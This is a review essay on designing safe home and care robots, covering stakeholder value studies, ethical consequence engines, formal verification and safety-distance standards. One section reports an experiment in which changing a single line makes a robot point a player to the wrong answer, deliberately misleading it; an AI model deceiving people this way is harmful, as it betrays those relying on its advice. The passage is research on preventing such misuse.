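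Safety is one of 26 topics listed by Abbo and colleagues. Its definition covers harm to users, and bystanders appear only under privacy. In their table, ten of the 43 reviewed papers raise safety, while 17 raise the worry that a robot will replace human company. Abbo and colleagues suggest that safety may come up less often because people do not yet think social robots are capable enough to be dangerous. The selection criteria probably also contributed, since they excluded service robots, physical assistive devices and transport robots, the machines most able to hurt someone. The list is a useful reminder of other things that can go wrong, but it does not reliably show how much people care about injury.

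Abbo and colleagues turned the list into a web tool, the HRI Value Compass, which takes researchers through questions about a planned robot. Of 46 researchers recruited for a pilot study, 20 finished it. They gave the tool 4.1 out of 5 for making them think about parts of a scenario they had not considered, but 2.9 for whether they would use it in their own studies. Nobody analysed the scenarios without the tool for comparison. End users took no part in the focus groups or the pilot, although 25 of the 43 papers report empirical work, much of it with users.

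### Disagreements in a nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, worked with 23 people whom a planned robot would affect at a Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session and accompany her there. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants explained what mattered at each step, then chose three of 14 value cards for that step. The study also included two workshops, and in one of them three residents reacted to a real robot. Zhong and Schmiedel identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety.

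Every group feared that residents would fall on the way. Residents wanted a robot overtaking them in the hallway to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. A therapist wanted a robot that a dizzy resident could lean on as she would on a caregiver. But a resident who has learned to lean on robots may lean on the next one she meets, and a light one on wheels will roll away from her. Engineers therefore have to make a robot strong enough to hold her or make it clear that it can't.

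The groups also disagreed with one another. Everyone except the residents stressed that the robot should try to persuade a resident who refused therapy, though all accepted that the decision was hers. Residents associated respect with being allowed to assert their rights, while two relatives thought the robot needed some polite authority. Caregivers wanted reports on residents' physical and mental condition, but one resident said she trusted the robot to keep what she told it confidential. Trust questionnaires that focus mainly on reliability could miss this kind of trust. The relatives did not want the robot to have any information about the family, an objection that could easily have gone unnoticed if only residents and staff had been studied.

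The sharpest conflict was over whether residents could walk back to their rooms alone, as some wanted. One did not want to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A caregiver replied that some residents cannot judge the danger and that safety comes first. Autonomy came up less often than safety in the interviews, but Zhong and Schmiedel explain that it arose mostly when a resident refused something, whereas a fall was possible throughout. How often a topic was mentioned is therefore a weak measure of its importance.

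A design change can sometimes ease such a conflict. Zhong and Schmiedel recount a study in which Kim and colleagues asked about a camera that detects falls in an older person's bathroom. Medical staff wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers saw observation as part of their duty. The answers led to software that still uses the camera to analyse the movements of the person's joints but does not store the camera data, so nobody can look through the pictures later.

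### Homes and cultures

Few people have lived with a capable home robot, so researchers often have to show them one. Fischer et al. (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, put Astro, a wheeled robot that maps and monitors a house, into a home for two months and looked for usability problems in its main tasks. They filmed both the tasks and the problems, and embedded a video of under three minutes in an online survey about acceptance. Unlike an advertisement, the video showed the robot's shortcomings, but respondents had never had the robot in their own homes. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), interviewers gave people the specification of a domestic robot and asked what they would need to know before having it at home, a decision that only a buyer gets to make.

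Preferences also affect how much time people spend near robots. *Why Automate This?* (2025) examines which household activities people want robots to take over, and whether this is explained by how long the activities take or how they make people feel. The chore people most want to hand over may be one that a robot does unsafely.

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared bystanders' views of a robot among 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Each participant saw one still picture of a cleaning robot, about a metre long and nearly as tall, and read a description of meeting it in public. On a seven-point scale of physical threat, the average was 2.52 in Germany and 3.27 in Japan. Acceptance of the robot's presence was slightly higher in Germany, at 5.74 against 5.44. Both groups judged the same robot, so the difference in threat ratings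 is one of perceived safety, and the survey cannot show which group judged the danger more accurately.

In Japan, trust and fear were directly linked to acceptance, while in Germany the direct links included usefulness, interest and anger. Zeng and colleagues call these effects causal, but they inferred them from answers given on a single occasion and specified in advance that acceptance came last in the causal order. If they are right about fear, a manufacturer could increase acceptance in Japan by making a robot look friendlier without making it any safer.

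Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 people with professional experience of healthcare or links to it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Everyone watched videos of four kinds of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or supported walking. The Latin American group rated all four more highly overall but was less inclined to use any of them. For example, it rated the robot that helps patients into bed 6.10 out of 7 overall, against 5.46 in the United States, but its rating for intention to use that robot was 3.74, against 4.35. The intention questions covered only the next 12 or 24 months, so a nurse who likes the robot but knows that her hospital cannot afford it would give a low answer. The difference may therefore reflect budgets more than values. Londoño and colleagues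 also pooled the responses from Mexico and Chile, which hides any difference between the two countries.

Survey participants listed lower risk as a benefit of the robots, and worried about dependability, human oversight and lost jobs. But each had first read a description that presented lifting robots as a way to prevent injuries and walking robots as a way to reduce the risk of falls, so participants who called the robots safe may partly have been repeating what they had read. The survey also did not include the patients whom the robots would lift.

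### From autonomy to a robot's rule

Zhong and Schmiedel propose a compromise for the resident who wants to walk back alone. The robot may negotiate with her, but it accepts her decision and notifies the staff, who can intervene. The value behind this is autonomy, and the design requirement is that residents can choose how they return. A programmer might write the rule as "when therapy ends, offer to accompany the resident, unless she declines, in which case let her go and notify a caregiver".

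This gives autonomy more weight than the caregiver did, and more than the participants in Draper and Sorell's earlier focus groups, who put autonomy first except where safety was at risk. Whether it protects the resident depends on timing. If her walk takes three minutes and the nearest caregiver needs five to reach her, the message will not prevent a fall, though it may shorten her time on the floor. It also tells the staff something she may have preferred to keep to herself.

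*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a systematic way to turn principles into rules for a robot. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, users and others agree on a principle and choose a proxy for it that the robot can check. They then link the proxy to one of the robot's capabilities and write a rule with a trigger, a response, a time limit and any exceptions. The paper's example is a home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot checks through voice recognition. If the robot finds the person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

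This rule leaves out much of the original value. A woman who has hit her head may refuse help she would normally want. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so a robot that applied the rule literally would wait when she most needed an ambulance.

The rule also conflicts with one that requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the woman falls, refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but her refusal forbids one until the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues show that software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot, and they suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot can then always meet the fire deadline, but it may still wait up to a minute to report a fire because of a refusal that concerned a fall. It would be better to let the smoke alarm cancel the ban. A further check of the rules as a whole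 found the fall rule too restrictive for the robot's purpose.

A rule can also have several exceptions. A care robot in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) opens the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, but still opens them if the undressed user is highly distressed. Each exception protects a value but adds something the robot could misperceive. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) derives nine rules of this type for a humanoid that supports diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. It leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary programming, so the elicited values do not govern some of the moments when a patient is in most danger. Developers of robots that run on language models may instead write rules in ordinary language, as a robot constitution.

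### Wishes and injuries

None of these studies compares falls, burns or any other safety outcome between robots designed with their users and conventional ones. The Swiss researchers, for example, left building and testing design features to future work. Their interviews are good evidence that residents fear being startled by a robot in the hallway and that relatives have interests a designer might overlook, but they are not evidence that a robot which signals and passes on the left knocks over fewer people.

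A comparison would be possible but would need a large trial. Suppose residents fall on one in a thousand walks back from therapy, and a robot designed with them halves that rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 walks with each robot. A home where 40 residents have therapy twice a week provides about 4,200 walks a year, so the trial would need about 23 homes for a year, and more if a few frail residents accounted for most of the falls. A smaller trial could count stumbles, which are more common, if the robot that reduces stumbles also reduces falls.

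## Robots built to foresee harm, follow norms and adopt human purposes

Requirements gathered through interviews and workshops still have to be implemented in a robot. Several research groups have built or designed prototypes that predict harm before acting, check commands against norms, turn a person's purpose into one of the robot's own drives, or infer that purpose by watching the person.

### Simulating an action before taking it

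A consequence engine is a module that simulates each possible action before the robot acts and scores the predicted outcome for people and the robot. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give the example of a person walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot that could reach her in time. The engine simulates each of the robot's four options, along with the person's likely path, and scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

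| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If all the robot's possible actions would leave the person equally safe, it chooses among those that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. In this example, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her, at some risk to itself, to prevent a fall that a robot designed only to avoid collisions would allow.

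The engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller. The robotics site Robohub describes it as a governor that rules out actions without selecting one. But ruling out three of four actions has almost the same effect as selecting the fourth.

The rule depends on the prediction that she will fall and makes no allowance for the chance that she will see the hole and stop. If she would stop with probability $q$, then on the table's scale leaving her alone has an expected danger of $10(1-q)$, while bumping into her has a danger of 4. The collision therefore reduces the expected danger only if $q$ is below 0.6. Most sighted adults in daylight would stop much more often than that, and a robot that kept bumping into them would do more harm than good.

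In the experiment, miniature wheeled robots called e-pucks played both the human and the rescuer. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The robot playing the human drove straight ahead and swerved to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. The rescuer got the other robot's position from a tracking system in the room, and its engine ran on a laptop. The engine began a new cycle every half second, and the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could cover about 300 simulated seconds. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each.

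Scoring 30 actions by hand would be impractical, so Winfield and colleagues used a formula. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine to verify it formally. Their paper, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describes the formula as a weighted sum of the rescuer's closeness to its goal, its closeness to the other robots, and any danger to itself or to them. The rescuer took the action with the highest total. A weighted sum can let progress towards a goal outweigh danger to the person, which the rule for the four actions in the table never allows. Winfield and colleagues prevented this by giving danger a large enough weight.

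When alone, the rescuer always reached its goal without entering the hole. When a second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route and approached that robot until the second robot's obstacle avoidance turned it away. The rescuer then resumed its journey. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs.

### Why the rescuer dithered

Winfield and colleagues then started two robots towards the hole at the same time and from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one robot 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times.

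The rescuer failed when the two robots were in equal danger, because the scores favoured neither and the engine kept no record of which one the rescuer had been heading for half a second earlier. The rescuer tried to reach both and got to neither in time. Its successes depended on chance differences in the setup. If one robot started slightly early or closer, the engine sometimes detected its danger first and sent the rescuer that way. Once that robot had turned, there was occasionally time to reach the other. The figure of 58 per cent therefore partly reflects how imprecisely the team placed and started the robots.

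Winfield and colleagues could easily have written a rule for breaking ties, but they deliberately left it out because they considered the choice a matter for ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to write "save the younger one", but a weaker reason to have no rule at all. Saving either robot is better than saving neither, and a coin toss or a rule to stick with the first choice would achieve that without ranking one above the other.

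*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes GenEth, a system that does take such decisions from ethicists. It learns from their judgements how to compare two actions on features such as harm, privacy and respect for autonomy, and it can give the comparison as the reason for its choice. Its developers connected it to a simulator for small humanoid Nao robots, in which the robot chooses among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication or alerting an overseer. Even GenEth could not have chosen between the two robots in danger at the hole, because they did not differ in any feature that an ethicist would mention.

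### The humanoid version

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built an Ethical Layer for real Nao robots, which stand about 60 centimetres tall. Simulation theory holds that thinking about an action uses the same mental processes as performing it. The Ethical Layer is added to the robot's usual levels of goals, tasks and movements, and checks their output before the robot acts.

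The layer cycled about once a second and compared at most five options. Two were fixed places in the arena, one of which Vanderelst and Winfield designated as dangerous. The others were points along the predicted path of a second Nao, which played the human. The controller dropped any of these points that the rescuer could not reach before the "human". The rescuer used the direction of the "human's" gaze to infer where it was going. It predicted that the "human" would walk there in a straight line and stop if the two robots came within half a metre of each other.

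Each predicted end point then received a safety score,

$$\text{safety} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}},$$

where $d$ is its distance in metres from the dangerous place. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and 0.92 at half a metre. If an option would leave the human's score at 0.75 or below, which happens within about 36 centimetres, only that score counts. Otherwise the robot considers whether the option obeys the human's orders and how safe it is for the robot, with obedience counting for more.

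Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's three laws as a test case, without endorsing them, and ran four experiments with a robot. With no orders and nobody in danger, the robot avoided a dangerous place. When a human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted them, even though this brought it closer to the danger than the human was. When the human had also ordered it to go elsewhere, it made the rescue before carrying out the order.

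Dennis and Fisher point out that the ordinary controller must already be using ethical considerations when it generates the options for the Ethical Layer to judge. If the layer had received only "go to A" and "go to B", it might have had no way to block the human's path.

The rescuer was also much faster than the human, walking at up to 8 centimetres a second while the human walked at up to 3. To have the same advantage over a child running at two metres a second, a kitchen robot would have to move at more than five metres a second, which would itself be dangerous.

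### Helpful, competitive and aggressive robots

A module that predicts harm to people can also be used to cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor represented the right and wrong answers, and the robot knew which was right, but the player, another Nao, did not. The robot could do nothing, walk to either spot or point at either one, and its prediction module assumed that the player would go wherever the robot pointed.

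An outcome's value for the player, $q_{\text{player}}$, rises with the player's final distance from the wrong spot, and its value for the robot, $q_{\text{robot}}$, rises with the robot's. A single line of code determines how the robot uses these values.

| What the robot maximises | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| $q_{\text{player}}$ | Points to the right spot if the player heads for the wrong one |
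| $q_{\text{robot}}$ | Goes to the right spot itself, whatever the player does |
| $-q_{\text{player}}$ | Points to the wrong spot if the player heads for the right one |

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted three runs for each combination of the line's version and the player's starting choice, 18 in all. The robots behaved as the table describes. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that law and regulation must. They consider making each robot authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

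The technical point is sound, and it applies to accidents as well as malice. In Carey's example of an uncorrectable robot, a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, and here too only a minus sign separates the helpful robot from the aggressive one. However, readable code also makes the change easy to find. Some physical safeguards, such as a lid on a mug, avoid the problem because editing the code cannot reverse their effect.

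The experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm an aggressive robot could do, because Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the player to follow every suggestion. A person who lost three games in a row on the robot's advice would probably stop taking it.

### Comparing a command with remembered scenes

A consequence engine evaluates actions by their predicted results. The robotic architecture DIARC can instead evaluate them by their resemblance to scenes that people have already found acceptable or unacceptable. Sarathy and colleagues work through the request "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" DIARC's language components turn this into the goal that the person has something that cuts tomatoes, instead of answering "yes". A goal manager then breaks the goal into finding the object, picking it up and bringing it to the person.

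The robot finds a suitable object by applying rules that connect an object's appearance with its uses. One rule, which has a confidence of 0.8, is that a sharp-edged object in a kitchen will cut. If the vision system is 0.95 confident that a knife has a sharp edge, and the robot is certain that it is in a kitchen, its support for "this knife will cut" is 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.76. Other rules govern the grip. The robot should normally hold a knife by the blade to offer the handle, but it may take the handle if the blade is dirty. The knife in the example is dirty, so the robot takes it by the handle, which leaves the blade exposed.

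Before each step, the robot searches its memory for scenes with a similar structure, such as who approaches whom, what they are holding and whether they give a warning. It compares bringing the knife with three scenes. An attacker surprising someone from behind with a baseball bat has a similarity score of 0.4465, a person surprising someone with a bouquet of flowers scores 0.4285, and a cook warning people before passing behind them with a hot saucepan scores 0.2910. The closest match, the attack, is morally unacceptable, so the robot revises its plan and alerts the person before moving towards her. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

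The bat ranks ahead of the flowers by only 0.018, and the procedure checks only whether the closest match is acceptable. With a slightly different description of the kitchen, the flowers might have come first, and the robot would have walked up with a knife unannounced. It would be safer to revise the plan whenever any of the closest scenes is unacceptable. Sarathy and colleagues offer a worked example of their proposal but no trial, so nobody knows how often a real kitchen would produce the wrong match.

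If no revision of the plan is acceptable, the procedure returns an error without explaining what was wrong. The robot can give a reason for refusing only if it knows which check the command failed. Suppose a visitor tells the tea robot, "Give the baby a sip of my tea." The robot may be unable to hold a cup to anyone's lips. It may also lack permission, because only the parents are allowed to tell it how to treat the baby. Even if a parent gave the order and the robot could carry it out, a norm against giving hot drinks to babies would forbid it.

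The reason a robot gives for refusing a command affects safety. Suppose a visitor tells a robot to give a baby a cup of tea. If the robot checks its ability first and reports only that it cannot hold the cup, the visitor hears no objection to the tea and may give it to the baby himself. If the robot says that only the parents can give that order, he may go and ask them. Whenever a norm against harm forbids a command, the robot should give that as its reason, even if it has other reasons to refuse.

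### Turning purposes into drives

Norms limit how a robot pursues a goal, but a robot that generates its own goals must also learn which ones its owner cares about. In some architectures, such a robot acts to reduce its drives, which are numbers that measure how urgent each of its needs is. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) uses language models to add human purposes to these drives.

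The process starts with a conversation. One language model questions the user until the user confirms that it has understood the purpose, or tells the user that this robot cannot achieve it. Another model divides the agreed purpose into missions, each consisting of a desired end state and a weight. A third writes a drive function for each mission, which should be zero only when the mission is complete and should grow as the robot gets further from completing it. If the purpose is to arrange apples by colour, one mission is to have the red apple on the right side of the table, with a weight of 0.4 and the drive

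$$\max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{\text{red}}),$$

where $x_{\text{red}}$ is the apple's position from left to right. When the apple is at 0.2, the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero when the apple reaches 0.5. The robot still has to learn for itself how to get the apple there.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the conversation on three tasks: arranging apples, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 ambiguous requests for each task, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table". They then used cosine similarity to measure how close the model's final description of each task was in meaning to one they had written themselves, with 1 meaning identical. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Showing the model a picture of the intended result raised the scores, but only conversation made them consistently high. Conversations took three rounds on average with a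 picture. Without one, they averaged 4.5 rounds and took as many as 11.

The team wrote the requests themselves, so the test cannot show how a newcomer would phrase a request or whether they would tolerate 11 rounds of questions. Text similarity is also a poor test of safety, because "keep the tea near the child" and "keep the tea away from the child" share most of their words and may score as close in meaning.

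An expert then judged whether the missions and drives would work. Conversation increased the share of valid missions, but even with it, the drives for the stacking task failed in six of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace these failures to ambiguities that the conversation had not removed. They also noticed that the model wrote essentially the same drives every time when the purpose was clear, but often different ones when it was vague. A robot could therefore generate the drives several times and, if they differ, ask the user another question.

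Finally, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave the missions and drives to a robot, which had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot quickly learned the right sequence and consistently finished in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. They set up the task both in simulation and with a physical robot but do not report separate results, so the physical robot's success rate is unknown.

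None of these tasks could easily hurt anyone, and the weights would need to change before the method could protect people. A weight is supposed to reflect a mission's importance, but in the apple task the four weights rise from 0.2 to 0.8 because the prompt gives later steps higher weights. Keeping hot tea away from a child matters throughout a task, so a weight based on the order of steps would not reflect its importance.

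Even a high weight on a child's safety might not protect her. Suppose a robot tries to minimise the sum of its weighted drives. "Tea on the table" has a weight of 0.4, and its drive is the mug's distance from the table in metres. "Child away from tea" has a weight of 0.8, and its drive is 1 minus the child's distance from the mug in metres, or zero if she is more than a metre away. The robot is holding the mug two metres from the table, and the child is half a metre from where the mug would go. Waiting gives a total of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while delivering the tea gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the robot puts the tea within her reach. Her safety would have to be a limit on the robot's actions that it could not trade against its other drives.

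### Inferring what a person is doing

A robot cannot ask a person what she is doing every time it needs to know, and people near it may not want to talk. *CASPER* (Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2022) describes an architecture that infers a person's goal from her movements. It first reduces the scene to coarse relations, such as "near the hobs" or "moving towards the sink", so her exact speed and route do not matter. It uses her distance, movement and heading to estimate which object has her attention. It then classifies each moment as one of five movements, such as walking or picking something up, groups the movements into actions and compares the actions with a library of plans. A knowledge base filters out absurd interpretations, such as a person putting the table in the oven.

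In 15 trials in a simulated kitchen, a simulated human made breakfast, had a drink or cooked lunch, and CASPER identified the goal every time. Random guessing would be right about five times, so the method clearly works in that kitchen. CASPER's plan for helping was always to wait until the human had finished and then wash up. When Vinanzi and Cangelosi switched off the knowledge base, CASPER was just as accurate but took longer to identify the goal.

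The human in these trials pursued only goals that were in the library. When Vinanzi and Cangelosi tested the goal reasoner separately, they gave it washing followed by cooking, which fitted no plan, and it produced no explanation. A child climbing towards the hobs would not fit a plan either. CASPER took an average of 42 seconds to recognise breakfast and 82 to recognise lunch. That is fast enough to help with the dishes, but too slow for the child in the earlier example, who reaches the robot in a second and a half. Vinanzi and Cangelosi acknowledge that someone has to write the plans and the knowledge base by hand.

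*Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture*, from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, describes a design that also keeps a separate record of what each person believes. Suppose the father leaves his mug on the counter and goes out, and the robot moves it to the table. When he comes back, he walks to the counter. A robot that assumed he knew about the move would conclude he wanted something else. A robot with the LAAS design calculates what a rational person with his beliefs would do for each possible intention, so it can infer that he wants the mug and tell him where it is.

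This could matter for safety, because a person with her back to the robot may not know that it is carrying something hot. The design also has the robot wait if a person is already working where it needs to reach. The LAAS team had built several of the components, but the paper reports no trial of the whole architecture.

### Few runs and obliging stand-ins

A robot that fails often can still succeed in every trial of a short series, just as the 200 tea deliveries could easily miss a rare accident. CASPER's 15 successes rule out only failure rates above about 18 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, since $0.82^{15}$ is about 0.05. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand times, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. These calculations assume that the runs are a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet, which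 is doubtful when its builders choose the runs.

Using robots as stand-ins for people introduces a further bias. The Nao rescuer predicted that the human would walk in a straight line and stop half a metre away, and Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed the stand-in to do that. Their experiments therefore tested whether the rescuer could act on a correct model of the stand-in, but not whether the model is correct for people. A frightened child, for example, might speed up or dodge round the robot.

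In *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2021) report a test in which two robots had to pass each other, each using a consequence engine to predict what would happen. Four times out of five they passed smoothly. Otherwise they turned into each other's path and performed a short "dance", like two people in a corridor, before getting past. People also predict and adjust, so a robot with a consequence engine could end up in the same dance with a person carrying hot tea, who might spill it.

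The builders also supplied information that a home robot would have to find out for itself. Winfield and colleagues had put the hole in the e-puck rescuer's simulation in advance, and the rescuer could not respond to changes in its surroundings. Dennis and Fisher found that case studies of the other ethical-reasoning systems they surveyed similarly relied on very simple ways of gathering evidence or on ready-made information.

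Demonstrations are better at exposing faults than at establishing safety. One run in which the rescuing robot dithers is enough to show that the design has this fault. Builders could look for more faults by letting people outside the team choose the scenes and by replacing the stand-in with a real person who can see the hole.

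## Formal proofs and engineered safety limits

Even many trials of a robot only sample what it might do. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, so it can rule out faults that no trial triggered. Engineers can use proofs to check a robot's decision rules, or to limit its movements regardless of what those rules output.

### Checking the consequence engine

A model checker is a program that tests a logical statement against every sequence of states another program can reach. Dennis and colleagues used a checker that runs the program itself, so they did not need a simplified copy that might hide an error. The checker only handles Java, but the engine that steered the e-puck robots was written in Python. The team therefore wrote a new engine, and their proofs apply to that version and not to the code used in the arena.

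The new engine has two rules. The first simulates each available action and attaches its predicted outcomes, such as "human in hole" or "robot in collision". The second filters the actions, using a severity number for each outcome and a ranking of who takes priority. If $A$ is the set of available actions and $s_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the total severity of action $a$ for humans, the engine first keeps

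$$A' = \{a \in A : s_{\text{human}}(a) \text{ is as low as possible}\}$$

and then keeps the actions in $A'$ that are least severe for the robot. From whatever is left, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal. No amount of progress can therefore make up for extra danger to a human.

Dennis and colleagues checked the engine without modelling its environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision and robot in collision. This gives 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 possible combinations. The checker covered them all and proved that the code follows the priorities its designers intended. If the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole, every other action is predicted to do so too. If it selects one predicted to put the robot in the hole, every alternative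 is predicted to put the robot or a human in the hole or involve a human in a collision.

They also placed the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the robot never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

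Yet the second human fell into the hole with a probability of 0.71875, while the first never did. The robot could not tell that the humans were in danger until they moved, and by then it had gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The hole lay between the robot and the second human. The theorem still held, because it guarantees a rescue only when there is a safe path.

The robot's first move broke none of the engine's rules, since nobody was in danger yet. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot avoid a move that seems harmless but prevents the robot from helping later. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. Its strict ranking would forbid the robot from coming slightly too close to a person even to avoid being destroyed.

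### Filtering each movement

A safety filter checks each commanded movement and changes or blocks those that would take the robot out of a defined safe region. To define the region, an engineer chooses a function $h$ of the robot's situation that is positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It can never fall faster than $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it, so a robot that starts inside the region stays there. If the controller requests a forbidden command, the filter usually substitutes the nearest permitted one. Engineers call $h$ a control barrier function if a permitted command exists in every situation in the region.

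Suppose the tea robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the child. Let $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. If the child stands still, the robot may approach at up to $\alpha h$, which is 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.1 at 0.6 metres. The robot therefore slows gradually instead of braking at the boundary, which also helps avoid spilling tea from an open mug.

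If the person runs towards the robot at 2 metres a second, her speed alone reaches the allowed closing speed when she is 2.5 metres away, so the robot must stand still. When she is 1.5 metres away, it must back off at 1 metre a second. If there is a wall behind it, the robot has no permitted command and the guarantee fails. No choice of $h$ can keep a robot at least half a metre from someone who can outrun it. In that case, engineers can promise only that the robot will not be moving when she reaches it.

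Feng and colleagues suggest assessing how controllable a robot is partly by how often it satisfies its barrier conditions, along with how fast its hardware interlocks respond. A filter that runs 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour, so a satisfaction rate of 99.9 per cent allows 180 violations an hour. These would be harmless if they were spread over an hour in an empty kitchen, but they could also all occur in the 3.6 seconds when a child is beside the robot.

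### How far away is far enough

Factory standards have a more modest aim, which is that a robot stops before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the distance this requires. In 2025 its content moved into a revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 of that standard covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the work cell, where sensors and layout determine how much separation is available.

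If the robot brakes evenly and the speeds stay constant until then, the protective separation distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + C + Z.$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. $C$ allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensors detect it, and $Z$ covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

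Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.25. With a combined allowance of 0.2 metres for $C$ and $Z$, they must start at least 1.09 metres apart. The table shows how this distance changes when one condition is different.

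| Situation | Person's movement (m) | Robot's movement (m) | Allowances (m) | Separation needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Robot slows to 0.25 m/s, same deceleration | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Child runs at 2 m/s | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Person is certain to come no closer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Robot takes 5 seconds to react | 8.48 | 5.15 | 0.20 | 13.83 |

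Most of the required distance in the standard example comes from the person's walking. The robot cannot control this, but it can stop sooner so that the person covers less ground. Slowing down helps mainly because the robot then stops in 0.075 seconds instead of 0.3. In the last row, a reasoning model needs five seconds for each decision, so the required distance is 14 metres, which is longer than most kitchens.

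Engineers can also use the formula directly as a safety filter. If $h$ is the measured distance minus $S$, the robot must begin stopping when $h$ reaches zero. Standards for mobile robots generally take a similar approach and calculate the room needed for a safe stop. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes an exception, a technical report on robots in public areas. The report sets a minimum "shy distance" that a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are inattentive, untrained and unprotected.

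### Why the standard assumes an approach

Many people who come near a robot are only walking past. If the robot could detect this with certainty, it would need to keep a distance of 0.45 metres in the example instead of 1.09, and could keep working while someone passed 0.8 metres away. A system that recognises intentions could therefore prevent many unnecessary stops.

When the system does not measure a person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. A person walking past can turn towards the robot in less time than the robot takes to stop. Without this assumption, the robot would not have slowed down for that person, and would be 64 centimetres short of the distance it needed.

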